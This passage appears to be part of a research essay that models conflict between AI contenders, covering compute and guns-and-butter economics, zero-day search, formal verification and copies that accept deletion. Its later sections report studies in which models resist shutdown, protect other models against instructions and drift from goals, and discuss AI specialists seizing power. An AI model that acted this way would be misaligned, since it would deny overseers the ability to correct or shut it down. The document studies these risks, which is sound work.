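So far the two sides have been equal or nearly equal, but real contenders may have very different amounts of compute. Even then, in the guns-and-butter model, the side with more compute often doesn't take most of the output.

Suppose side 1 has 100 units of compute and side 2 has 50, with m = 1 and all output open to seizure. Each side puts 37.5 units into guns. Together they produce 75 units of butter, and each expects half. Side 1 uses 37.5 percent of its compute to fight, and side 2 uses 75 percent.

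This happens because both sides face the same trade-off. When their guns are equal, one more unit of guns improves either side's odds by the same amount and takes one unit of butter out of the same pool. Side 1 therefore has no reason to build more guns than side 2. It puts its extra compute into production, and side 2 can expect to get half of what that compute makes. Hirshleifer called this tendency of poorer contenders to improve their relative position the paradox of power. Side 2 is still worse off than in peace, with 37.5 units of butter instead of 50, but side 1 loses far more.

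Equal division has a limit, because a side can't fight with more compute than it has. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that it requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is one third when m = 1. If side 1 has 100 units and side 2 has 20, side 2 puts everything into guns. Side 1's best reply is to put about 29 units into guns, which gives it about 59 percent of the output. That is less than its 83 percent share of the compute, so the paradox still holds in a weaker form. Side 2 gets about 29 units of butter, more than the 20 it could have made in peace.

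A higher m favours the richer side, but m has to rise a long way before that side's share of the output exceeds its share of the compute. With 100 against 50, side 1 has two thirds of the compute, and by the model's formulas it gets more than two thirds of the output only if m is above about 4.3.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, the most of the five leading developers it studied, and SpaceXAI used about 0.62 million, the least. The ratio is 2.8 to 1, just inside the limit at m = 1, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be outside it. If the two fought as in the model, each would commit about 590,000 chips to fighting, which is 34 percent of OpenAI's compute and 96 percent of SpaceXAI's, and they would split the output equally.

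No company is likely to behave like this, partly because most of what companies produce is safe from seizure. Secure property weakens the paradox considerably. If only a fifth of output is contested, then with 100 units of compute against 50, each side puts 7.5 units into guns. They still split the contested part equally, but each keeps the rest of its own output. Side 1 ends up with 87.5 units and side 2 with 47.5, close to the 100 and 50 they would have had in peace.

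The split is also unequal if the contenders dislike risk, or if their products are worth more in combination. In either case, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the side with more resources is more likely to win. Both conditions seem plausible for AI companies, which depend on each other's chips, data centres and software. So the paradox of power is a reason to doubt that a contender with twice the compute will get twice as much from a conflict, but not to expect an equal split.

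All these results depend on the ratio between the two sides' compute, so copying changes the balance only if it changes that ratio. If 100 against 50 becomes 10,000 against 5,000, nothing changes, but if it becomes 10,000 against 500, side 2 drops below the limit and side 1's share rises. The ratio can shift quickly, since one company may secure a large supply of chips while its rival waits for a data centre.

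### Unequal productivity

The two sides may also differ in how much they produce with each unit of compute. As in the earlier example, the more productive side buys fewer guns. If side 1 is b times as productive as side 2, its chance of winning is

p1 = 1 / (1 + b^(m/(m + 1)))

At m = 1, side 1 gets 45 percent of the output if it is one and a half times as productive as side 2, 41 percent if it is twice as productive, and one third if it is four times as productive. These shares again don't depend on the amount of compute, as long as both sides produce something. With equal compute, both do until side 1 is about 5.8 times as productive, after which side 2 puts all its compute into guns.

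Side 1 gains from being more productive, but its opponent gains more. Suppose that each side has 100 units of compute and that side 1's productivity rises from one unit of butter per unit of compute to four. Total output after fighting rises from 100 to 250. Side 1's expected income rises from 50 to about 83 and side 2's from 50 to about 167, so side 2 gets more than three quarters of the gain even though it did nothing to produce the improvement.

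Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the people who lived best were those who fought or commanded fighters, such as knights and kings, rather than those who produced the most. But the result depends on skill at producing not carrying over to fighting. Side 1 is better than side 2 at making butter, but a unit of its guns is no better than a unit of side 2's. This assumption may be reasonable for a skilled weaver who becomes an ordinary soldier, but it's less clear that it holds for an AI agent that can do many kinds of work.

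### Whether general-purpose agents narrow these differences

If both sides can run the same agent, their productivity may become more similar. One company's programmers might be four times as productive as another's, but two copies of the same agent on the same hardware should do about equally well. In the example above, if side 2 caught up with side 1, each would expect 200 units of butter instead of 167 and 83. The balance would then move towards an equal split instead of staying as it was with human labour, and the side that used to be more productive would gain the most.

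Some developers release models that anyone can download and modify, as Hadfield and Koh note, so contenders can more easily use similar agents. Training in one field may also carry over to others, so a contender might not need a separate advantage in each. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best models quickly. A lagging contender can therefore reach the leader's present level fairly soon, though the leader may have advanced further by then.

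Other factors keep contenders unequal. Companies can train a general model further on data that only they have. Hadfield and Koh also describe a possible feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, the company uses that data to improve them, and it then copies each improvement to all its agents. A company that starts ahead might extend its lead this way. If compute becomes scarcer, the price of using the best models will probably rise, and poorer contenders may have to use weaker ones.

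Even if a gap in quality remains, it may no longer help the weaker side. If side 1's agent is twice as good as side 2's at both work and fighting, the effect is the same as having twice as much compute, and at m = 1 the two sides split the output equally. If it were twice as good only at work, side 1 would get just 41 percent. With an agent four times as good, side 1 gets about 55 percent if the advantage covers both work and fighting, but a third if it covers only work. A general-purpose agent could therefore remove the penalty for being productive without making the two sides equal.

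Whether this happens depends on how closely skill at useful work correlates with skill at attack. An agent that is good at finding mistakes in its owner's software may be almost as good at finding them in someone else's. Skill at designing medicines or managing a warehouse might be much less useful in a fight.

### What has to hold for the balance to stay the same

The argument works best for two established rivals that run similar agents, add compute at similar rates and fight over a constant fraction of what they produce. The effect of luck must also grow with the size of their forces, as it would if each side's copies shared the same flaws. Under these conditions, replacing workers with copies makes the conflict larger without changing the balance.

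Equal growth is probably harder to maintain with compute than with people. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The R of a contender that rents its hardware depends on its suppliers, who may refuse to let it use their machines in an attack or may side with its rival. A contender might also grow by seizing its rival's compute.

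Scale could also change m or the contested share, which are both fixed in the argument. More copies might expose more output to seizure, or they might find and repair weaknesses in their owner's systems, so that defence improves as both sides grow.

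## The view that enough copies on both sides favour the defender

In the models so far, each side uses the same guns to attack and defend. In computer security, attack and defence are different jobs, since an attacker needs one way in and a defender has to close all of them. If both sides keep adding copies, the defender may eventually close every gap, leaving extra attackers nothing to find. On this view, more compute on both sides makes attacks easier for a while and then much harder.

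Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, made this argument about both armies and software. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Garfinkel of Garfinkel and Skaperdas.) In their example, a country that walls off half its border gains little, because the attacker goes around the wall. Completing the wall doubles its cost but far more than doubles its value. When Germany invaded France in the Second World War, it exploited a gap along the Belgian border, where the French had not extended the Maginot Line, apparently in part because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

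Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It matters for AI agents because, as they point out, easy copying could change who wins by letting both sides use more of what they already have, even if neither gains a new kind of weapon.

### A search for flaws

Their software model is about zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four.

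Suppose that a system has N flaws. The attacker puts A units of effort into looking for them and the defender puts in D, where one unit finds one flaw until there are none left. The defender patches every flaw it finds. Both sides search at random and independently, so the defender has missed any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

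The min terms are there because nobody can find more than N flaws.

With N = 100 and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker finds 10 flaws. The defender has missed 90 percent of them, so the attacker has 9 zero days. If both sides raise their effort to 50, the attacker has 25 zero days. At 90 it has 9 again, and at 100 it has none. The attacker has the most zero days when each side has found half of the flaws.

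Defenders' searches do little to stop attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. If the attacker has found 10 of the 100 flaws, the next one the defender finds has a one-in-ten chance of being one the attacker knows. If the attacker has found 90, the chance is nine in ten. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders' searches hardly reduce the number of zero days, because attackers are unlikely to know about the flaws that defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

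Even an attacker with far more resources has no zero days once the defender has found every vulnerability. An attacker with twice the defender's effort has 50 zero days when the defender's effort is 50, but only 10 when it is 90 and none when it is 100.

But if the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender gains an advantage only at very high levels of effort. An attacker needs N/(N − D) units of effort to find one zero day on average, which is 2 units against a defender with 50 and 10 units against a defender with 90. If both sides make an effort of 99 and each finds exactly 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. If an attack needs four zero days at once, as Stuxnet did, the attacker still has an 85 percent chance of having them when both efforts are 96. At 97 it has no chance, because the defender has missed only three.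 These chances are calculated from the model's assumptions and are not published results. They suggest that 90 percent coverage may help a defender much less than the fall from 25 zero days to 9 implies.

### When the pattern should appear

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, although it can also arise without them. First, an attack fails, or nearly fails, at any point the defender has fully covered. Second, the defender can fully cover every point if it invests enough. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and gain something there. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one point and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

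Ground invasions fit these conditions, and the defender doesn't even need full coverage to stop one. In one version of their model, the front has ten points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit of force is the largest army that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has two units, the defender spreads its force evenly, the attacker concentrates on two points, and 1.2 units get through. If each side has five units, none get through. Software defenders do need full coverage, because finding half of a program's flaws doesn't stop attackers from using the other half.

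Missile attacks on a ship probably don't fit this view, because interceptors sometimes miss. Suppose the attacker fires ten missiles, the defender fires one interceptor at each, and half of the interceptors hit. Five missiles get through. If each side fires 100, 50 get through. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is feasible, since the interceptors would get in each other's way.

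Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to later work, but it looks more like the missile case than the software case. A filter that stops 99 percent of fraudulent messages lets through 10 if attackers send 1,000, but 10,000 if they send a million. Their argument therefore seems to apply better to weaknesses that someone can remove for good than to attacks that a defender must stop one at a time.

Where this view applies, it partly addresses the worry that more copies would open more property to seizure. The contested share of property would first rise and then fall as both sides added copies, if that share depends on how many zero days attackers hold.

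### When both sides' copies find the same flaws

Two copies of the same agent may notice the same flaws in a program, just as they may make the same mistakes, whereas two people may notice different ones. This overlap helps the defender, because the defender patches the flaws it finds and the attacker benefits only from those that it alone has found. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 50, the attacker will have 25 zero days on average, but if both sides find the same 50, it will have none.

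Partial overlap between the two sides' searches also helps the defender. Suppose 50 of the flaws are easy to find and 50 are hard, and both sides find all the easy ones before any hard ones. At an effort of 25 each, the attacker expects 12.5 zero days, compared with about 19 if the searches were fully independent. At 50 each, it has none, because both sides have found all the easy flaws and nothing else. At 75 each, it again expects 12.5.

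Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. They therefore left open whether automation would favour attackers in the short run, and suggested using data on how often different tools do so. For flaws in general, they cited a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which supported, though not conclusively, Rescorla's view that attackers and defenders seldom find the same ones.

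Overlap doesn't protect a defender who searches less than the attacker. If both sides work through the same list in the same order, the attacker's zero days are the A − D flaws that only it reaches. An attacker with 12 units of effort against the defender's 10 has two zero days, and one with 1,200 against 1,000 has 200, if the software has at least 1,200 flaws. As in the difference form of the contest success function, the result depends on the size of the lead.

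The model also has only one round, so it leaves out which side finds a flaw first. An attacker who finds a shared flaw a week before the defender can use it before a patch exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding more rounds would not usually change the overall pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

### Whether defenders can afford to cover everything

A defender with too little compute may never reach the stage where it has the advantage. This is the main objection in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Most automated security tools used to need little computation, so a defender could run them on everything it owned. The most capable AI systems cost much more to run. If that continues, defenders may be unable to afford to run them on all their systems, while an attacker can still afford to use them on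 the one part it has chosen to attack.

A small example shows how this can also undo the benefit of overlap. Suppose a defender has ten systems with ten flaws each, and both sides find the easiest flaws in each system first. The defender has 50 units of effort and spreads them evenly, so it patches the five easiest flaws in every system. An attacker who spreads 10 units evenly finds only the easiest flaw in each system, which the defender has already patched. But if the attacker puts all 10 units into one system, it finds all ten flaws there, including five that the defender missed, and gets in with a fifth of the defender's effort.

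How serious this is depends partly on how fast attackers' success grows with the tokens they use, and on whether security is a spending race, as some people claim. Some replies don't depend on either question.

Defenders can share the cost of patching, because many organisations use the same software libraries and one patch can protect all of them. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching a system as a single defender. Sharing doesn't help with software that an organisation has written only for itself. Even where sharing would help, everyone may wait for someone else to pay, as in Boyce and Bruner's model of property protection.

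Attackers also have to pay running costs, so a defender may not need to find every flaw. Suppose that each search costs one unit and a zero day is worth ten. Once the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws, each search by the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a zero day, so searching only breaks even. If running costs fall to a tenth of their old level for both sides, the defender has to find 99 flaws to keep the attacker at break-even. But each flaw costs a tenth as much to find, so the defender's total cost falls from 90 units to 9.9. In this calculation, which is not a published result, cheaper copies make it easier to discourage attackers. This works less well against an attacker such as a government, which might value a zero day at thousands of times the cost of a search. The defender would then need to find more than 99.9 percent of the flaws.

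CNAS's report describes whether attackers or defenders win as something that governments and companies can measure and influence, for example by funding research on AI for defence. It doesn't conclude that attackers must win.

### New flaws and slow repairs

The basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them all the time. If they add ten a month to a system, and the defender finds and patches half of all existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 20 just after each month's additions and 10 after each month's patches. If the defender finds and patches 90 percent, the numbers are about 11 and 1. Better searching removes old flaws, but an attacker who looks at the right time can always find the new ones. If copies of AI agents also write more software, there may be more new flaws.

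The defender can respond by searching new code before releasing it, when attackers usually can't see it. If the defender catches 90 percent of the new flaws at that stage and keeps searching afterwards as before, about one flaw remains after each release instead of 11. The model doesn't include this advantage over attackers.

Slow patching is probably a bigger problem. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software (programs whose code is public). By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check, and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. That share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports. But a patch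 protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic notes that the count doesn't show how many have.

The next table shows why this matters. It uses the model with N = 100 and equal effort, except that the defender patches only some of the flaws it finds. The figures are calculated from the published formula.

| Effort of each side | Zero days if the defender patches all the flaws it finds | If it patches 80% | If it patches 50% |
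|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The table counts a flaw as a zero day if the defender knows about it but hasn't patched it, since the attacker can still use it. If defenders patch 80 percent of what they find, more effort on both sides eventually helps them, but much less than in the original model. If they patch half or less, more effort never reduces the number of flaws that attackers can use.

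Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Its guide for security teams, *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), similarly concludes that teams can now easily run many searches at once, while checking, ranking and patching the results have become the bottleneck. So although copying removes the limit on labour for finding flaws, defenders still depend on a fixed number of people to repair them. Attackers don't need a maintainer's approval, and CNAS points out that failures do less harm to attackers than to defenders, especially when the attackers don't mind collateral damage. A failed attack may waste only some compute, but a faulty patch can shut down the system it was supposed to protect.

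Copies could take over more of the repair work. How much this helps will depend on whether maintainers come to trust patches that no person has read. A mathematical proof that the patched program is safe might give them a reason to.

### How close to complete defensive checking can get

Ordinary searching can't show that no flaws remain. The number of suspected flaws found by Anthropic's project has grown from 23,019, reported in an earlier update covering more than 1,000 open-source projects, to 37,966. The later total includes findings from more models, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign that the models are running out of flaws to find.

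Formal verification could provide the full coverage the argument needs. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, with a computer checking each step. In the software model, a proof removes a whole class of flaws from N, so an attacker can't find a flaw of that class with any amount of compute.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled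 program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far more than people could read, but a small trusted program checked them.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This supports the defender's side of the argument, because the same process found the flaws, repaired them and showed that no more of that kind remained within the limits of the proof.

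The proofs have significant limits. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests use. They assume that the program does one thing at a time and loads no other code while it runs, and that the hardware works correctly. The programs were also compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. Days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the choice of processor may not be a lasting obstacle. Anthropic also published a list of properties that Claude failed to prove.

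Google DeepMind's work on Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages, covered more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the compiled code has several of the protocol's main security properties, such as ensuring that people exchanging messages are who they claim to be. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the project took four weeks. It found no new flaws, but the system correctly identified known flaws when the researchers tested it on older versions. The coverage was again partial, because the proofs were about a test program for one-to-one messaging and not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

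A proof also depends on unproved assumptions. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe how the processor works and what security means, and a mistake there could make a correct proof misleading. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the software that ran a verified program, which the proof did not cover.

Many serious flaws don't cause crashes. Claude found one in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can rule out logic bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach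 and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the rules has become the hard part now that AI can do much of the proving.

Proofs can still help a defender who can't cover everything. In the model with 100 flaws, if proofs ruled out 70 of them, an attacker with equal effort could expect at most 7.5 zero days instead of 25. The defender would also need to find only the other 30, so full coverage would take less effort. But those 30 would include the logic bugs, which the defender would still have to find by searching, and people would still have to approve the repairs.

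## The view that copying favours groups whose members accept deletion

AI agents might want to survive, as people usually do, so copies may not all be equally willing to fight, a possibility the arguments so far leave out. If one contender's copies don't mind deletion, that contender can take risks that its rivals can't, and it can replace any copy whose loyalty it doubts. On this view, easy copying favours groups whose members care more about the group than about themselves, and such groups may come to dominate both markets and wars.

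### Copies that work for the group

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) made this argument about uploads, the simulated human brains that Hanson had discussed. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

The group's first advantage is in ordinary work. It can save a worker's state when the worker is most alert, run a copy of it for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. A copy that wanted to go on living would object to both practices. Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of running an upload, even a modest advantage lets the group outbid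 other uploads for hardware, and those that depend on wages can no longer afford to run.

The same methods can produce loyal fighters. A group can test one copy at length, stage situations that tempt it to betray the group, and inspect its software. Other copies started from the same saved state begin with the same motives, so the results apply to them too. Experience might change their values, but they can agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values change much. If the enemy destroys some of them, the group starts more. An army like this wouldn't have the problem of Friedman's spearmen, who each do better by running away.

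Shulman suggests several reasons why a mind might accept these terms. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. To them, deletion might be no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy made the night before carries on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people value something above their own survival. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

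Superorganisms might also be able to enforce the kind of treaty that the guns-and-butter model rules out. Shulman proposes that two superorganisms could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side. If the superorganisms regularly returned the inspectors to earlier saved states, each could let the teams into its territory with less fear of leaking its secrets.

### The cost of losing a copy

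In the basic model, a group that makes a unit of guns gives up only the butter it could have made with the same resources. Real fighters may also die, and those who want to survive will demand extra pay for the danger. If each raid carries a 1 percent chance of death and a fighter values survival at 10,000, that extra pay is 100 per raid. When a copy that accepts deletion is destroyed, the group loses only the machine and whatever the copy learned since its last backup. If the machine is worth 200 and the learning 50, the expected loss at the same 1 percent risk is 2.50 per raid, or 0.50 if the machine survives and only the learning is lost.

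Let L be the expected loss per unit of guns, measured in butter. If either fighter could have produced goods worth 100 in the time a raid takes, L is 1 for the fighter who wants to survive and 0.025 for the copy. Side 1 now chooses its guns to maximise

V1 = p1 × (2R − G1 − G2) − L1 × G1

It stops adding guns when the gain from a better chance of winning equals p1 + L1. At m = 1, combining this with side 2's condition gives

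p1 = (1 + L2)/(2 + L1 + L2)

and the two sides together buy 2R/(2 + L1 + L2) units of guns. The table uses R = 100. Income includes the expected cost of losses, and the figures extend the published model and are not published results.

| Which fighters accept deletion | Guns of side 1 and side 2 | Side 1's chance of winning | Income of side 1 and side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 25 and 25 | 50% | 50 and 50 |
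| Side 1's only | 44 and 22 | 66% | 87 and 23 |
| Both sides' | 49 and 49 | 50% | 50 and 50 |

A side gains a great deal if it alone has fighters who accept deletion, so its rival has a strong reason to find such fighters too. Once both sides have them, the sides buy almost twice as many guns as before and are no better off. At m = 0.5, they are slightly worse off, with about 67 each instead of 71.

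Whether copies have backups matters as much as whether they accept deletion. If a copy has spent so long inside a target without a backup that its death would destroy learning worth 5,000, L rises to 0.52. Side 1's chance of winning then falls from 66 to 57 percent, even though its copies are as willing to die as before.

The advantage over human fighters also depends on how dangerous the fighting is for people. People who carry out cyberattacks may risk prison but rarely death, so accepting deletion probably gives AI agents little extra advantage over them. The advantage would be larger in a physical war, or against AI agents that want to keep running and expect deletion if they are caught.

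### Accepting the loss of nine tenths of the group

In Shulman's most extreme example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. For attackers who care about their own survival, a 90 percent chance of death is a disaster. A superorganism could treat the losses like its routine deletions and replacements, because it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and run new copies. The threat of retaliation might therefore fail to deter it.

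The comparison with ordinary deletion omits a large loss of hardware. A group that deletes a copy at work keeps the machine, but a strike that killed 90 percent of the copies would presumably destroy most of their machines too. Shulman thought that an economy of uploads might double in size every few weeks, in which case the tenfold growth needed to recover would take only months. With today's chip factories and power stations, rebuilding would probably take years.

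Suppose two contenders each have 100 units of compute and, as in the basic model, net 50 a year while they arm against each other. A first strike leaves the aggressor with 10 units and no rival. If it needs a year to rebuild, it nets 40 less that year than if it had not struck, and 50 more each year after, so it comes out ahead after about 22 months. If it needs ten years to rebuild, it comes out ahead after 18 years. These figures ignore the resources used in rebuilding and the chance that a third contender attacks while the winner is weak.

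The strike is much less attractive where property is mostly secure. If only a fifth of output is open to seizure, each contender nets 90 a year without the strike. Even an aggressor that could rebuild in a year would then need nine years to come out ahead. So a willingness to lose members doesn't by itself make such a war worthwhile, because the other reasons against it depend on hardware and on what the contender could earn in peace.

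### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to produce and less useful than Shulman supposed. Evolution and human organisations have produced a lot of loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more than the members of a family, and the members of a team share them more than the people of a nation. Hanson takes this as a sign that values are hard to coordinate in large groups.

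One reason may be that a mind's values can't easily be separated from the rest of it. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of resources. *Technical Report* (2025), which evaluated whether language model agents keep to their assigned goals, gives this some support. It found that every agent it tested drifted further from its goal in long tasks where it had to adapt and came under pressure to do something else.

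Frequent resets would limit the drift, but they would also erase what a copy has learned. A fresh copy could recover some of this by reading its predecessor's notes, though it might also pick up the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents kept to their goal under pressure when they managed a simulated hedge fund. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too. Copies of a single strong agent may be safer, since they would inherit records from an equally strong agent.

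Resets also make it harder to specialise. If every worker comes from one saved state, the group needs a state that does reasonably well at everything, and Hanson notes that such a state may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Copies could specialise instead, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He also suspects that making people more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already adapted them to loyal teams. This point is weaker for AI agents, which don't share that evolutionary history.

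Hanson also argued that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains without shared values. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers often outcompeted them, but none of this required devotion to a common cause. Similarly, an upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. It could accept this deal peacefully without being devoted to a superorganism. A superorganism would still need property rights to protect it from other groups, and applying those rights among its own copies would take little extra effort.

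But contracts need someone to enforce them. Hanson's argument seems strong for hiring and replacing workers in a country with functioning courts, but it is weaker for Shulman's war, where the two powers have no court to turn to. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but he doubts that it requires shared values and points out that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly.

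The two disagree mostly about scale. Hanson concedes that it will often be efficient to train one worker intensively and copy it for many tasks. He accepts that those copies will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, which might make groups somewhat larger than they are now. But he denies that this is a reason to expect a group on the scale of a civilisation. Even somewhat larger groups would reduce fighting, because when copies that used to compete merge, there are fewer contenders and the fighting share falls, though it reaches zero only when a single group remains.

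### Specialists that may turn on their creators

Copies might specialise in fighting, among other tasks. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI would have good reason not to create such a specialist. In his model, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI with no power wants resources to make paperclips. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specific goals, and that to gain power it needs an AI that specialises in doing so.

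The new AI might then take its creator's resources. Gans says that a control problem exists if the new AI has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker hold between them, and is stronger than the creator. A specialist in gaining power meets all three conditions. It would put every resource it could take into gaining more power, leaving the creator with no paperclips. An AI that foresees this never switches the specialist on. It would still create research specialists, because they can't take anything by force.

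The creator could try to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it captures. Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain that it had enough power, or that its creator wouldn't need it again, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off.

An exact copy has the same motives as the original, so the first condition isn't met, but whether this avoids the problem depends on what the motives are about. If the original wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, its copy wants the same outcome, and either would gladly give its resources to the other. If the original wants to keep running or to own resources, the copy wants those things for itself, so their interests conflict. Shulman's solution to this conflict is training. An upload that cares equally about two future copies of itself would want them to care equally about each other, and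 so would have a reason to train them to do so.

Exact copies are also no better at fighting than the original. In Gans's model they would be of little use, because weaker agents can't join forces against a stronger one. In the guns-and-butter model, they add to a contender's guns as long as it has the compute to run them. A contender may therefore have to choose between many ordinary fighters that it can trust and a smaller number of excellent fighters that it can't trust.

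General-purpose agents could make this choice easier. The same agent can write software or attack it, depending on its instructions, so its owner may not need to create a mind with different goals. Gans accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself and still commit to its original goals. A copy that only receives new instructions seems close to that case. A copy that its owner has retrained for months to gain power is closer to the specialist Gans describes, and testing the original would reveal little about that copy.

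### How current models treat their copies

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether training can make a model accept replacement by a copy. Hao and Ho took five models that anyone can download and trained versions of each to give different answers about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), others with their goal, and others with the single running process. The training text contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then proposed to each model that it be shut down and its work handed to an identical copy.

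The original models approved 47 percent of the time. Versions that identified with something a copy would share approved between 74 and 95 percent, and those that identified with their running process approved 11 percent. So training on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues about identity was enough to produce something like the attitude Shulman describes, at least in answers to hypothetical questions.

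The training also had side effects. Versions that accepted replacement by a copy were less willing than the original models to accept replacement by an unrelated model. They also approved an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose 42 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the original models. A group of such copies might easily give up any one member but resist attempts to shut down the whole group.

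Without special training, models may not accept deletion at all. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* acted against their instructions to protect another model from shutdown. Acceptance can also depend on a single word. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) told models that they had to earn credits to pay for their computing and would be shut down if they ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often let itself run out if this gave 10,000 credits to an instance that the prompt called its "continuation". It almost never did so when the prompt called the instance a "fork", although both descriptions specified the same weights and history. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 let itself run out to benefit almost any other model, related or not. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter this behaviour dramatically, so it may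 not predict what the models would do elsewhere.

Accepting deletion is also different from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 percent of cases. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model was either far more cooperative than that or entirely uncooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differed 48-fold between models and depended more on which company had trained a model than on its size or generation. Four Anthropic models cooperated about 70 percent of the time, and two small OpenAI models between 1.5 and 6.3 percent. Copying an agent also copies its disposition, so a million copies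 of an uncooperative model might each act in their own interest even though they all have the same values.

Telling copies of a model that they are playing against themselves doesn't reliably make them cooperate more. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had four copies of a model decide how many of their 10 points to put into a shared pot each round. When the prompt asked for collective welfare, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were told this contributed up to 2.5 points more. GPT-4o showed no significant change, and copies of Llama 4 with a selfish prompt contributed less.

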